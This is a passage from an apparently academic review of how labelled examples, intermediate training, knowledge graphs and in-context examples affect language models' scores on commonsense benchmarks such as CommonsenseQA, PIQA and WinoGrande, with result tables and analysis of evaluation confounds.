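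Zhou and colleagues left out the 11-billion-parameter T5 model because they lacked the computing resources. Some recent work with larger models puts the knowledge in the prompt without changing the weights. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) does this with models of 70 and about 120 billion parameters, and *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) does it with facts from ConceptNet. Those results can't show whether extra training on the same knowledge would still reduce the need for labelled examples.

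Large models may benefit less from injected knowledge. Given three examples of a relation, GPT-3 wrote acceptable commonsense triples 72% of the time, so a large model already has much of the knowledge COMET could provide. It is also less likely to need thousands of training questions to learn the multiple-choice format.

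## Does training on related tasks first reduce the need for labelled examples?

Much of the benefit of injected knowledge seems to come from practice with questions. Intermediate training provides this practice directly by training a model on labelled examples of other tasks, either before the target task or alongside it. It can greatly reduce the number of target-task labels needed when few are available. After training on six other commonsense benchmarks, T5-large scored 63.3% on CommonsenseQA with 10 labelled examples. Without that training, it needed 865 examples to reach 63.2%. But the six benchmarks contain more than 300,000 labelled questions, and much of what the model learned from them was probably how to answer multiple-choice questions.

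### Three recipes

Those results come from Lourie and colleagues, who grouped aNLI, CosmosQA, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande into a collection called RAINBOW. They trained about 4,800 models in over 200 experiments, mostly starting from T5-large. They wrote each question as a tagged text that begins with the name of its dataset, and compared three recipes:

- Multitask training mixes the target task with the other tasks and trains on all of them at once.
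- Sequential training starts with a mixture of the other tasks and then trains on the target alone.
- Multitask fine-tuning starts with a mixture that includes the target and then continues on the target alone.

The table gives T5-large's development-set accuracy in per cent. In each column, one RAINBOW task is the target and the other five are the related training tasks.

| Labels | Recipe | aNLI | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | WinoGrande |
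|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | Target only | 65.6 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 | 51.1 |
| 280 | Multitask | 73.0 | 62.5 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 65.3 | 55.8 |
| 280 | Multitask fine-tuning | 72.6 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 69.1 | 64.7 | 56.5 |
| 280 | Sequential | 73.6 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 67.1 | 58.8 |
| All | Target only | 77.8 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 73.8 | 77.0 |
| All | Multitask | 78.4 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 74.8 | 72.1 |
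| All | Multitask fine-tuning | 79.2 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 82.2 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| All | Sequential | 79.5 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 82.2 | 75.5 | 78.7 |

With 280 labelled examples, every recipe helped on every task, and sequential training added between 8 and 32 points. With the full training sets, sequential training added at most 2 points, and multitask training lowered accuracy on three tasks. Accuracy fell most on WinoGrande, from 77.0% to 72.1%.

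Multitask training probably hurts because the model never trains on the target alone. If six datasets share the training equally, the target gets only a sixth of it, and the final weights have to work for all six. This matters little when the target has 280 examples, which the model can go through many times anyway, but more when it has 40,000. Sequential training rarely hurts because its last stage uses only the target. The damage from mixing also seems reversible, since further training on WinoGrande alone brought the multitask model up to 78.2%.

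Lourie and colleagues' detailed results contain exceptions to their claim that sequential training beat the baseline on every RAINBOW task at every training-set size. On PIQA, sequential training scored 45.3% with 10 examples and 41.6% with 30, compared with 50.7% and 51.7% for the baseline. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the sequentially trained model probably distinguished the better solution from the worse one but matched them to the wrong answer labels. With 91 examples it scored 73.1%, while the baseline was still at 52.8%.

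### How many labels does it save?

CommonsenseQA isn't part of RAINBOW, so a model can train on all six RAINBOW tasks before learning it. Lourie and colleagues estimate that this cuts the CommonsenseQA examples needed from about 10,000 to about 5,000, but the estimate is imprecise because they report two scores for the baseline with all its examples, 71.6% and 72.0%. By linear interpolation, the model trained on RAINBOW needs about 5,200 examples to match the first score and about 7,100 to match the second.

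That result used multitask training. For sequential training, the next table gives the number of CommonsenseQA examples each size of T5 needs to match its own baseline, again estimated by linear interpolation.

| Model | To match a baseline with 2,667 examples | To match a baseline with 9,741 examples |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small (60 million weights) | About 1,900 | Never matched |
| T5-base (220 million) | About 2,100 | About 6,900 |
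| T5-large (770 million) | About 390 | About 4,600 |

Lourie and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from training on related tasks first. They also note that they gave every model the same number of training steps, although smaller models need more. T5-small learned little from RAINBOW, scoring 31.8% on HellaSwag and 54.6% on PIQA after training on both, so it had little to carry over to a new task. The trend may therefore depend on how well a model learns the practice tasks rather than directly on its size.

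UNICORN is the 11-billion-parameter T5 after training on RAINBOW. With full training sets, it scored 91.8% on CosmosQA and 79.3% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 90.3% and 78.1% for the same T5 without RAINBOW. Both gains are much smaller than those with only a few hundred labelled examples.

These savings leave out RAINBOW's own labels, which were expensive to collect, although researchers can reuse them for any number of new tasks.

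### Common sense or multiple choice?

Lourie and colleagues compared training first on RAINBOW with training first on the general language tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE. With 280 labels, T5-large averaged 49.4% on the six RAINBOW tasks without extra training, 47.5% after GLUE, 51.8% after SuperGLUE and 67.4% after the other five RAINBOW tasks, all with the sequential recipe. The RAINBOW tasks therefore seem to help because of their commonsense content.

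However, T5's pretraining already included GLUE and SuperGLUE, so training on them again could teach it little. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of this earlier exposure from a real advantage of RAINBOW. The collections also differ in format, since the model chooses among written options in every RAINBOW task but classifies a sentence or a pair of sentences in most GLUE tasks.

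Another experiment suggests that task format matters a great deal. In JOCI, a commonsense dataset, the model reads a situation and rates a possible inference on a five-step scale from "very likely" to "impossible". RAINBOW didn't improve T5-large's accuracy on JOCI. With 280 JOCI examples, the model scored 42.6% with RAINBOW and 43.3% without, and with the full training set it scored 57.5% and 58.0%. The same multitask method had raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 35.1% to 63.2% with 10 examples. If RAINBOW had mainly made T5 better at judging what is plausible, it should have helped with JOCI too. This is only one dataset, but the result agrees with Chang and Lu's finding that exercises with little commonsense content helped RoBERTa about as much as HellaSwag did.

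### Why knowledge graphs didn't help

Lourie and colleagues also added ConceptNet and ATOMIC to the training. T5 received a triple's relation and either its subject or its object, in tags, and had to write the missing part. They mixed these examples with the target task, using the multitask recipe. The table gives development accuracy in per cent.

| Labels | Added to the target task | aNLI | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | WinoGrande |
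|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | Nothing | 65.6 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 | 51.1 |
| 280 | ATOMIC | 65.8 | 49.1 | 46.8 | 53.2 | 34.5 | 49.6 |
| 280 | ConceptNet | 65.5 | 42.7 | 46.6 | 54.5 | 34.7 | 50.2 |
| 280 | Both | 66.3 | 46.0 | 47.8 | 54.4 | 34.1 | 49.9 |
| All | Nothing | 77.8 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 73.8 | 77.0 |
| All | ATOMIC | 78.3 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 79.9 | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| All | ConceptNet | 78.0 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
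| All | Both | 78.0 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 76.6 |

They conclude that only Social IQa benefits, possibly because its questions come from ATOMIC. The WinoGrande score of 78.2% is weak evidence of another gain, because it is the best of three versions of the exercise and the other two scored 76.8% and 76.9%. With 280 labels, adding ATOMIC raised the six-task average by less than half a point, while adding the other five RAINBOW tasks in the same way raised it by 15 points.

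Yet Li and colleagues used questions made from ConceptNet to reduce the need for labels, and Zhou and colleagues used inferences from COMET, a model trained on ATOMIC, to raise accuracy. Their methods differ from this one in the format of the exercises, the order of training and the amount of text.

The best evidence on format comes from Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*. They turned triples into multiple-choice questions by writing each triple as a sentence and removing its ending, which became the right answer. The two wrong answers came from other triples with the same relation, provided that the subjects shared no important words. For example, one question is "losing weight is for", with the options "being healthier", "embedded software" and "buying things in store". ATOMIC gave them 535,000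 training questions. A second set of 157,000 came mainly from ConceptNet, the lexical database WordNet and the fact collection Wikidata.

They trained RoBERTa-large without adding an output layer. The model scores each option by the average log-probability of the words in the completed sentence, $S_i$, and the training loss for a question with $m$ options is

$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \neq y}\max(0,\ \eta - S_y + S_i)$$

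where $y$ is the right option. The loss reaches zero once the right option beats every wrong one by a margin $\eta$. For comparison, they joined each question to its right answer and trained RoBERTa to fill in hidden words in the resulting sentences. The table gives accuracy without any labels from the five benchmarks.

| Source | Form | aNLI | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | Social IQa | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
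| None | None | 65.5 | 45.0 | 67.6 | 47.3 | 57.5 |
| ATOMIC | Sentences | 62.9 | 43.8 | 65.8 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| ATOMIC | Questions | 70.8 | 64.2 | 72.1 | 63.1 | 59.6 |
| Other graphs | Sentences | 65.3 | 57.3 | 67.2 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| Other graphs | Questions | 70.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 54.8 | 59.4 |

Training on ATOMIC triples helped only on Social IQa when the triples were written as sentences, much as in the experiments of Lourie and colleagues, but it helped on all five benchmarks when they were written as questions. Format isn't the only difference, because the questions also include wrong answers and the sentences don't. The effect of format should also shrink once the model has labelled examples from the target task, because it learns the format from those too.

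The table also shows roughly how much the content of the training questions matters. CommonsenseQA comes from ConceptNet, and ATOMIC mostly covers social events, but questions from ATOMIC still raised CommonsenseQA accuracy by 19.2 points, compared with 22.9 for questions from the other graphs. Most of that gain therefore doesn't depend on matching facts. On Social IQa, ATOMIC questions added 15.8 points and the others 7.5, so about half of the gain depends on the content. On the remaining three benchmarks, the choice of graph changed accuracy by less than a point.

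The order of training probably explains less. Lourie and colleagues suggest that sequential training might have made the graphs more useful, and Li's and Zhou's teams did train on the knowledge first. But with the RAINBOW tasks and 280 labels, switching from multitask to sequential training added only about 3 points to the average. Zhou and colleagues also found that training on bare triples before the target task made T5 worse, so putting the graph first is not enough.

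The amount of text doesn't seem decisive either. Zhou and colleagues used 10 million full sentences, but Ma and colleagues got large gains from 157,000 short questions. The negative result seems to be about training models to complete triples, and doesn't show that the graphs contain nothing useful.

Research on factual knowledge offers some support for a barrier between formats. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed a language model through pretraining and checked when it could give each fact in each of six formats. Once the model could give a fact in one format, it could give it in a second format by the expected time in only 32% to 72% of cases, depending on the format. Multiple choice had the highest rate, though, so this barrier can explain only part of the trouble with knowledge graphs.

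### How many generated questions are enough?

Zhang, Ilievski and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Zero-shot Adaptation with Commonsense Knowledge*, trained RoBERTa and T5 on samples of 1% to 100% of a larger set of such questions. RoBERTa-large did best with 5%, averaging 66.8% on the five benchmarks, the same as Ma and colleagues had reached with their whole set. The length of the training runs implies a full set of roughly 900,000 questions, so 5% is about 45,000. T5 did best with 33% of the questions. With that sample, its version with 3 billion weights reached 71.9%, about 7 points higher than with the 5% sample.

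Zhang and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa needs fewer questions because the training resembles its pretraining, whereas T5 must learn to respond to a new prefix by judging each option true or false. If they are right, part of what T5 learns from the extra questions is again the form of the task.

Random sampling worked as well as almost any other way of choosing the questions, and selecting hard ones was risky. Zhang and colleagues trained T5-large on the 5% of questions whose answers it was least confident in during an earlier training run. It then got 7.7% of CommonsenseQA questions right, far below the 20% expected from guessing. Many of the training questions probably had wrong labels, which would have taught the model to prefer bad answers. In Ma and colleagues' sets, people agreed with the official answer only 78% to 81% of the time. One question asks what "a person can" do and offers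 "cost several thousand dollars", "expressing boredom" and "check snow level". Only one is marked right, although all three could be true.

Attempts to make the questions harder failed for similar reasons. When Ma and colleagues filtered the ATOMIC questions with AFLite, RoBERTa's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 64.2% to 46.4%, because many of the remaining questions had more than one right answer. When they instead chose wrong options that resembled the question, the score fell to 55.6%. They suspect that this method taught the model a shortcut, which was to pick the option least like the question.

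The type of knowledge matters when the number of questions stays the same. After training on 5% samples, RoBERTa-large averaged 66.8% if it had first been trained on questions about time and the order of events, 60.8% if those questions were about categories, and 56.6% if it had seen no such questions. The category questions may also have been easier or less natural, so the 6-point difference may not be due only to the type of knowledge.

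Training on the generated questions helped RoBERTa-large most on the benchmarks derived from the graphs. Zhang and colleagues' version gained 18.9 points over plain RoBERTa-large on those two benchmarks and 4.5 on the other three. The gains were also largest for questions with short and dissimilar options, like those in the generated questions. Zhang and colleagues themselves ask whether such models have "merely learned how to answer questions statistically". They also state that the questions help most on benchmarks with little connection to the graphs, but this describes the advantage of their T5 over earlier systems, not the benefit of the questions.

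### What counts as zero-shot?

All of these scores are reported as zero-shot. Ma and colleagues use the term for a system with no access to the target task's training or development questions, whatever else it has trained on. *Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering* (2019) explains that such a rule is meant to keep a model from learning the quirks of a particular dataset. Training on generated questions is consistent with that aim, although it can introduce quirks of its own. But the resulting scores no longer measure what a model can do without practice at the task.

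The amount of training on related tasks has grown. In *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) trained the language model DeBERTa on about 849,000 questions with pictures. It averaged 77.9% on the five benchmarks, compared with 84.0% for the same model fine-tuned on each benchmark. More than half of the questions came from two datasets that people annotated, so the training still depended on human labelling. Park and colleagues also report results with the best balance of text and picture for each benchmark, and finding that balance seems to require labels from the benchmark.

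Little of the gain comes from the pictures. DeBERTa averaged 45.6% without any training on questions, and an earlier method raised this to 73.9% by training on text questions alone. The 45.6% is also a poor measure of DeBERTa's knowledge, because it includes a below-chance score of 44.8% on PIQA, which suggests that the scoring method didn't suit the model before it was trained on questions.

Instruction tuning is intermediate training on a much larger scale. Each training example pairs an instruction that describes a task with a completion that carries it out. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) traces the method to studies that fine-tuned models on many language datasets to help them generalise to new tasks. Instructions have an advantage over the dataset names in RAINBOW, because the name of an unfamiliar dataset doesn't describe the task. The model has to work out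 the task from its first labelled examples, as the PIQA results suggest.

Instruction tuning also reduces the number of labels needed afterwards. *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners* (2023) tested this on 119 general language tasks. Instruction-tuned models beat the previous best results with 25% of the training data when trained on one task at a time, and matched them with 6% when trained on all the tasks together. The percentages don't show how many examples each task used, and the averages don't separate commonsense tasks from the rest.

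It is often unclear whether instruction data already include the target task. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the training data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA. Both models did better than LLaMA on tasks with more than one example in those data. Some of that improvement could come from instruction tuning in general, but the result shows why a claim of zero-shot performance is hard to trust without access to the training data.

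### Practising the format of the test

Pretraining itself now often includes this kind of practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 models that their developers described as only pretrained. Some developers had mixed instruction data into the pretraining text, and others had chosen the text by its effect on benchmark scores. To measure the consequences, the researchers fitted the equation

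$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above the chance level $r$, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation.

The clearest result for common sense came from HellaSwag. The usual test compares the probabilities a model assigns to four possible endings, and on it the newer models had no significant advantage over the older ones (1.2 points). When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the endings and asked the models to pick one, the advantage grew to 11.4 points. They then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice datasets, and the advantage shrank to 0.9 points. The newer models had been better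 at multiple choice, with no sign that they knew more about everyday events. The HellaSwag tests included ten solved examples in the input, which evidently didn't make up for the older models' lack of practice.

*FineWeb2* (2025) confirms that models have to learn this format. It avoids lettered options when testing models early in pretraining, because they score at chance on them. Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark without using any questions, by pretraining it on similar text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) includes HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande in its zero-shot tests. It removes passages that share sequences of 8 to 13 words or word pieces with the benchmarks, which guards against copied questions but leaves in similar text.

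Training on related tasks first can change which models appear to have an ability. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic and professional knowledge, older models scored above chance only after about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations of pretraining. After fine-tuning on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, models pretrained with about a twentieth of that computation also scored above chance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend giving all models the same fine-tuning before comparing them.

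## Do large language models still need labelled examples for commonsense tasks?

Large language models have usually already been trained to answer questions, so they gain less from labelled examples of a particular commonsense task. By 2021, models with more than 100 billion weights did well on several standard benchmarks without examples, and adding a few dozen examples to the input raised their scores by eight points at most. Newer models score higher but still fail on some questions that people find trivial, and examples in the input can also mislead a model.

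### What examples added to GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, with no examples, one example or several (typically a few dozen) in the input. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of the best fine-tuned model of the time.

| Benchmark | No examples | One example | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
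| PIQA | 80.5 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| WinoGrande | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 57.6 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| Winograd | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 90.1 |

The examples added 7.5 points on WinoGrande and 7.8 on OpenBookQA, but almost nothing on HellaSwag or the original Winograd problems. The PIQA gain is hard to interpret because the few-shot score comes from the hidden test questions, while the zero-shot and one-shot scores apparently don't. OpenAI also flagged PIQA for possible contamination, meaning some test questions may have been in GPT-3's training text. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a similar pattern in a model three times as large. One example added little or even lowered accuracy, and the clear gains came with more examples.

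On WinoGrande, RoBERTa would need about 5,400 labelled examples to match GPT-3's zero-shot score and about 31,000 to match its few-shot score, by linear interpolation of RoBERTa's learning curve. The few dozen sentences in GPT-3's few-shot prompt can't contain as many facts as the 26,000 additional examples RoBERTa would need, so they must have helped GPT-3 mainly to use what it had learned in pretraining.

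### Gopher without the question

In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) tested DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, and five smaller models trained on the same text. They added a control that the GPT-3 tests lacked, in which the model picks the most probable option without seeing the question. They ran each few-shot test five to ten times with different examples and averaged the results. The table gives Gopher's accuracy in per cent.

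| Benchmark | Chance | Options alone | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 57.0 | 79.1 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| PIQA | 50 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 50.8 | 71.1 | 69.2 | 71.4 | 74.6 |
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 57.5 |

Gopher kept 76% of its above-chance accuracy on PIQA without the goal, and 59% on HellaSwag. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this to surface cues and artefacts in the datasets. But Gopher had no PIQA labels from which to learn the dataset's quirks, and it still chose the right solution about as often as RoBERTa did after training on the solutions alone (73.5%). It could only choose text that is more probable in general, and a nonsensical solution is improbable. This supports the view that many wrong PIQA solutions are implausible even without the goal.

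The control also changes how to interpret the gains from larger models. On PIQA, Gopher scored 3.1 points higher than the model with 7 billion weights, but it also scored 3.2 points higher without the goal, so it was no better at using the goal. On WinoGrande, by contrast, the gap between the two scores grew from 12.2 points for the smaller model to 20.3 for Gopher.

Sixty-four examples raised Gopher's score by 1.0 point or less on HellaSwag and PIQA, by 3.5 on WinoGrande and by 7.3 on Social IQa. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the Social IQa gain to the benchmark's unnatural wording, which made its answers harder for Gopher to predict than those of the other benchmarks until the examples showed it what kind of answer to give. They also cite a 2022 study by Min and colleagues in which examples with random labels could work as well as correctly labelled ones. If that is true of Gopher,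 the model learns more from the form of the examples than from their answers.

Smaller models benefited less from the examples. On WinoGrande, 64 examples lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64.6% to 62.0% but raised Gopher's.

### The scoring rule can matter more than the examples

A zero-shot score depends on how the experimenter converts probabilities into an answer. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ with $|y|$ words or word pieces, Hoffmann and colleagues compared three scores:

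$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}), \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{|y|}, \qquad s_{\text{PMI}} = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

The sum favours short answers, while the mean tends to favour long ones because the later words of an answer are easier to predict. The third score, pointwise mutual information, measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer, so an answer doesn't score higher just because it is likely without the question.

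They also varied the wording of the prompt and whether the model scored the whole text or only the answer. Depending on these choices, the accuracy of the model with 7 billion weights ranged from 50.8% to 70.5% on HellaSwag and from 62.5% to 78.7% on PIQA. The range was 4.6 points on Social IQa and 2.3 on WinoGrande. By comparison, 64 examples had lowered the same model's HellaSwag score by only 1.6 points.

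Hoffmann and colleagues recommend searching for good settings, as researchers do for learning rates. But that search requires labelled questions, so even a zero-shot score can depend on labels that go uncounted.

### What has changed since Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues extended the trend across their six models and estimated that a model would need at least 1.4 trillion weights to match people on HellaSwag and more than 100 trillion on the other three benchmarks. They concluded that neither scale nor a few examples would bring models to human level in the near future, and suggested explicit commonsense training, images or physical experience instead.

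The estimate held everything but model size constant, and it soon proved unreliable. *LINKED* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, a quarter of Gopher's size, scored 80.2% on WinoGrande. That is 5.6 points more than Gopher scored with 64 examples. GPT-4 scored 87.5%, still below the human score of 94.0%. On CommonsenseQA, the human score is 88.9%, and *LINKED* notes that large language models had passed 90% by 2023.

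With scores this high, these benchmarks are of little use for assessing the strongest models, and developers have turned to harder tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists knowledge and reasoning results for its finished models on tests including difficult science questions and mathematics competitions, but on none of the classic commonsense benchmarks. *No Second Run* (2026) includes commonsense tasks in its comparison of seven models that have had only pretraining, but summarises them in an average over 13 benchmarks that also cover code, mathematics and science. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has the highest average, 76.7, but models with similar averages could differ greatly in common sense.

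The classic benchmarks are still useful for small models and are usually run with few or no examples. *MobileMoE* (2026), a study of models for phones and similar devices, uses no examples for HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA. According to *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026), the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, used ten examples for HellaSwag and five for WinoGrande. Scores from the two sources aren't directly comparable.

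Without examples, small models can still score close to chance on some tasks. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a model with about a billion weights, trained on a hobbyist's budget, that scored 67.9% on PIQA, 43.7% on HellaSwag and 52.4% on WinoGrande. The WinoGrande score has a standard error of 1.4 points, so it is not clearly above chance. All three scores are within about three points of those of the 2021 Gopher-family model with 417 million weights, so small models don't automatically improve as the largest ones do.

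### Questions designed to trip models

When asked whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street, people see at once that the car has to get there too. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) collects 100 such questions in 20 categories of five, each built around a tempting wrong answer. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered them without examples or further instructions, and another language model judged the answers. "Thinking" marks versions that write out extended reasoning before answering, and consistency is the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every run.

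| Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 80.3 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 | 69.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7 | 24.0 |

Tang reports ten runs per question, but the totals in the results are out of 300, which fits three runs. This matters for consistency because a model is more likely to be right three times in a row than ten.

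Tang takes the gap between the two columns as a sign of "stochastic reasoning". For the best model, however, most errors were not random. Assuming three runs, an 80.3% chance on every question in every run would have given it all three runs right on only 52% of the questions, but it achieved this on 74%. It must have failed the same 7 to 16 questions in every run.

GPT-4o got every question about implicit physical constraints wrong, including those like the rental car question. A score so far below guessing suggests that a cue misled the model, as with BERT's zero on some HANS pairs. The likely cue here is the short distance, which usually does make walking sensible. Tang argues that the models know a car must be present to be returned but fail to use that knowledge. The scores alone can't establish this, because a model without the knowledge would give the same answers.

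The results don't measure common sense in general, because Tang chose the categories from known failures of language models. The questions are therefore harder for these models than a random sample of everyday questions would be. No people took the test, so we can't tell whether the three questions that every model failed in every run are fair. With 100 questions, the margin of error for a score of 80% is about 8 points, which is too wide to rank the Claude models reliably.

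Thinking raised accuracy by about 3 points in both pairs of models. Tang also reports that it lowered accuracy in some categories, such as everyday physics, where GPT-5.4 dropped by 26.7 points. But that category had only five questions, each run three times, so the drop amounts to four of 15 answers.

OpenAI's models improved by 31 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. The test dates from March 2026 and excludes the stronger models released since, so 80.3% is not an upper limit for current models. The results also don't show whether examples would help. A few solved questions might help a model avoid the trap, but if the less convenient option were right in all of them, the model might just learn to choose that option.

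### When the examples teach a shortcut

Large models seem to pick up such patterns. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, the model is given ten solved examples and must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In one example, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He loses, and his decision is labelled wrong. In another, David has a 70% chance of winning $250 and a 30% chance of losing $5. He wins, and his decision is labelled right.

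The intended rule is to work out the expected value, which is the average result if one could repeat the bet many times:

$$0.91 \times (-900) + 0.09 \times 5 = -818.55, \qquad 0.70 \times 250 + 0.30 \times (-5) = 173.50$$

But all ten examples also fit a simpler rule, that a decision was right if the person won and wrong if they lost. The two rules give different answers to the final question, in which David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The expected value is −$46.70, so taking the bet was a mistake, but under the simpler rule it was the right decision.

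Every label in the input is correct, but the ten examples include no counterexample to the simpler rule, just as a small sample of MNLI usually contains no counterexample to the word-overlap shortcut. McKenzie and colleagues found that small models answered about half of the 315 questions correctly, the chance rate. Models pretrained with more than about $10^{22}$ operations scored below chance because they had become able to follow the simpler rule. Accuracy recovered in Google's largest PaLM models, and GPT-4 did well.

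The examples may not be the only cause. People often judge decisions by their results, and a model could have learned this habit from ordinary text. A test of how much the misleading pattern matters would be to give the models ten examples that include bad bets that won and good bets that lost, then ask the same questions. The recovery of the largest models also fits Mosbach and colleagues' finding that larger fine-tuned OPT models generalised correctly from a few examples that didn't rule out the shortcut.

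NeQA, another winning task, shows that larger models can also do worse on everyday questions. It takes questions from OpenBookQA and inserts "not", as in "A beagle is not a type of" with the options "dog" and "pigeon". Small models scored about the same as random guessing, and many larger ones scored worse because they chose answers like "dog", which is linked to "beagle", as if the "not" were missing. Even the largest PaLM model did only slightly better than the next smaller one.

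### In the input or in the weights?

A few labelled examples can be placed in a model's input (in-context learning) or used to fine-tune it. The closest comparison of the two methods on commonsense tasks gives each 32 examples. GPT-3, using in-context learning, scored 92.0% on COPA and 80.1% on SuperGLUE's Winograd task. ADAPET, which fine-tunes a far smaller model, averaged 81.1% and 82.5% across its 16 settings. In-context learning did much better on COPA and slightly worse on Winograd, but the models differ so much in size that the scores are weak evidence about which method is better.

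Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute the contradictory results of earlier comparisons to poor controls. Some used different models or numbers of examples for the two methods, and others stopped fine-tuning after a single pass through the data. In their own test, they taught 18 open models artificial languages whose sentences are strings of symbols generated by fixed rules. Each model received between 1 and 1,024 strings, either in its input or as training data. They then used the probabilities each model assigned to strings to measure how well it could distinguish new valid strings from strings with errors.

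Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language, although the gap was small for some models. On related languages with slightly different rules, the two methods did equally well. Larger models were better at in-context learning but not at fine-tuning, which agrees with the results for Gopher and the smaller models in its family. Ghosh and colleagues chose invented languages so that models couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining. Their findings may therefore not apply to commonsense tasks, where models depend on what they learned in pretraining.

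In-context learning has a clearer advantage when a model must use facts in a new way. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", then asked reversed questions, such as whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The model answered these questions better with all the facts in its input than after fine-tuning on them. The difference was largest with descriptions of fictional celebrities. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the descriptions in the input but close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model kept choosing names that had been answers in training.

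The advantage has limits, since fine-tuning by itself did better than chance when the reversed fact belonged to a larger system of related facts. Neither method did well on categories about which the model had learned only a single fact. Lampinen and colleagues also closed most of the gap by having a model write rephrasings and consequences of the training facts and adding these to the fine-tuning data.

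If the same holds for everyday facts, training a model on a labelled example that says steel is harder than wood may not help it answer whether wood is softer than steel. This would be another reason why labelled examples cover common sense so slowly. But large models have usually learned such facts already from many different texts, so they don't need to learn them from labels.

Models now accept longer inputs, so a prompt can hold far more examples. Lampinen and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 in which hundreds or thousands of examples improved results on difficult datasets. The experiments on Gopher used at most 64, and most of its gain on Social IQa came with the first ten.

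### Knowledge that the model writes itself

If a large model has the knowledge but doesn't always use it, asking it to state relevant facts first might help more than showing it solved questions. Li, Cao and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5. Their method, LINKED, works in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 writes five pieces of knowledge about the question without answering it.
2. A filter, built from the much smaller DeBERTa, scores each piece for how likely it is to lead to the right answer.
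3. GPT-3.5 reads the best pieces, answers the question three times, and the majority answer counts.

For example, one question says that Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter to watch TV because one of them wakes up late. The filter's top-ranked remark was that a person may stay up because he doesn't need to wake up early, and its lowest-ranked remark had Hunter staying up late.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 questions from each benchmark. All the methods use GPT-3.5, and the plain version gets three solved examples.

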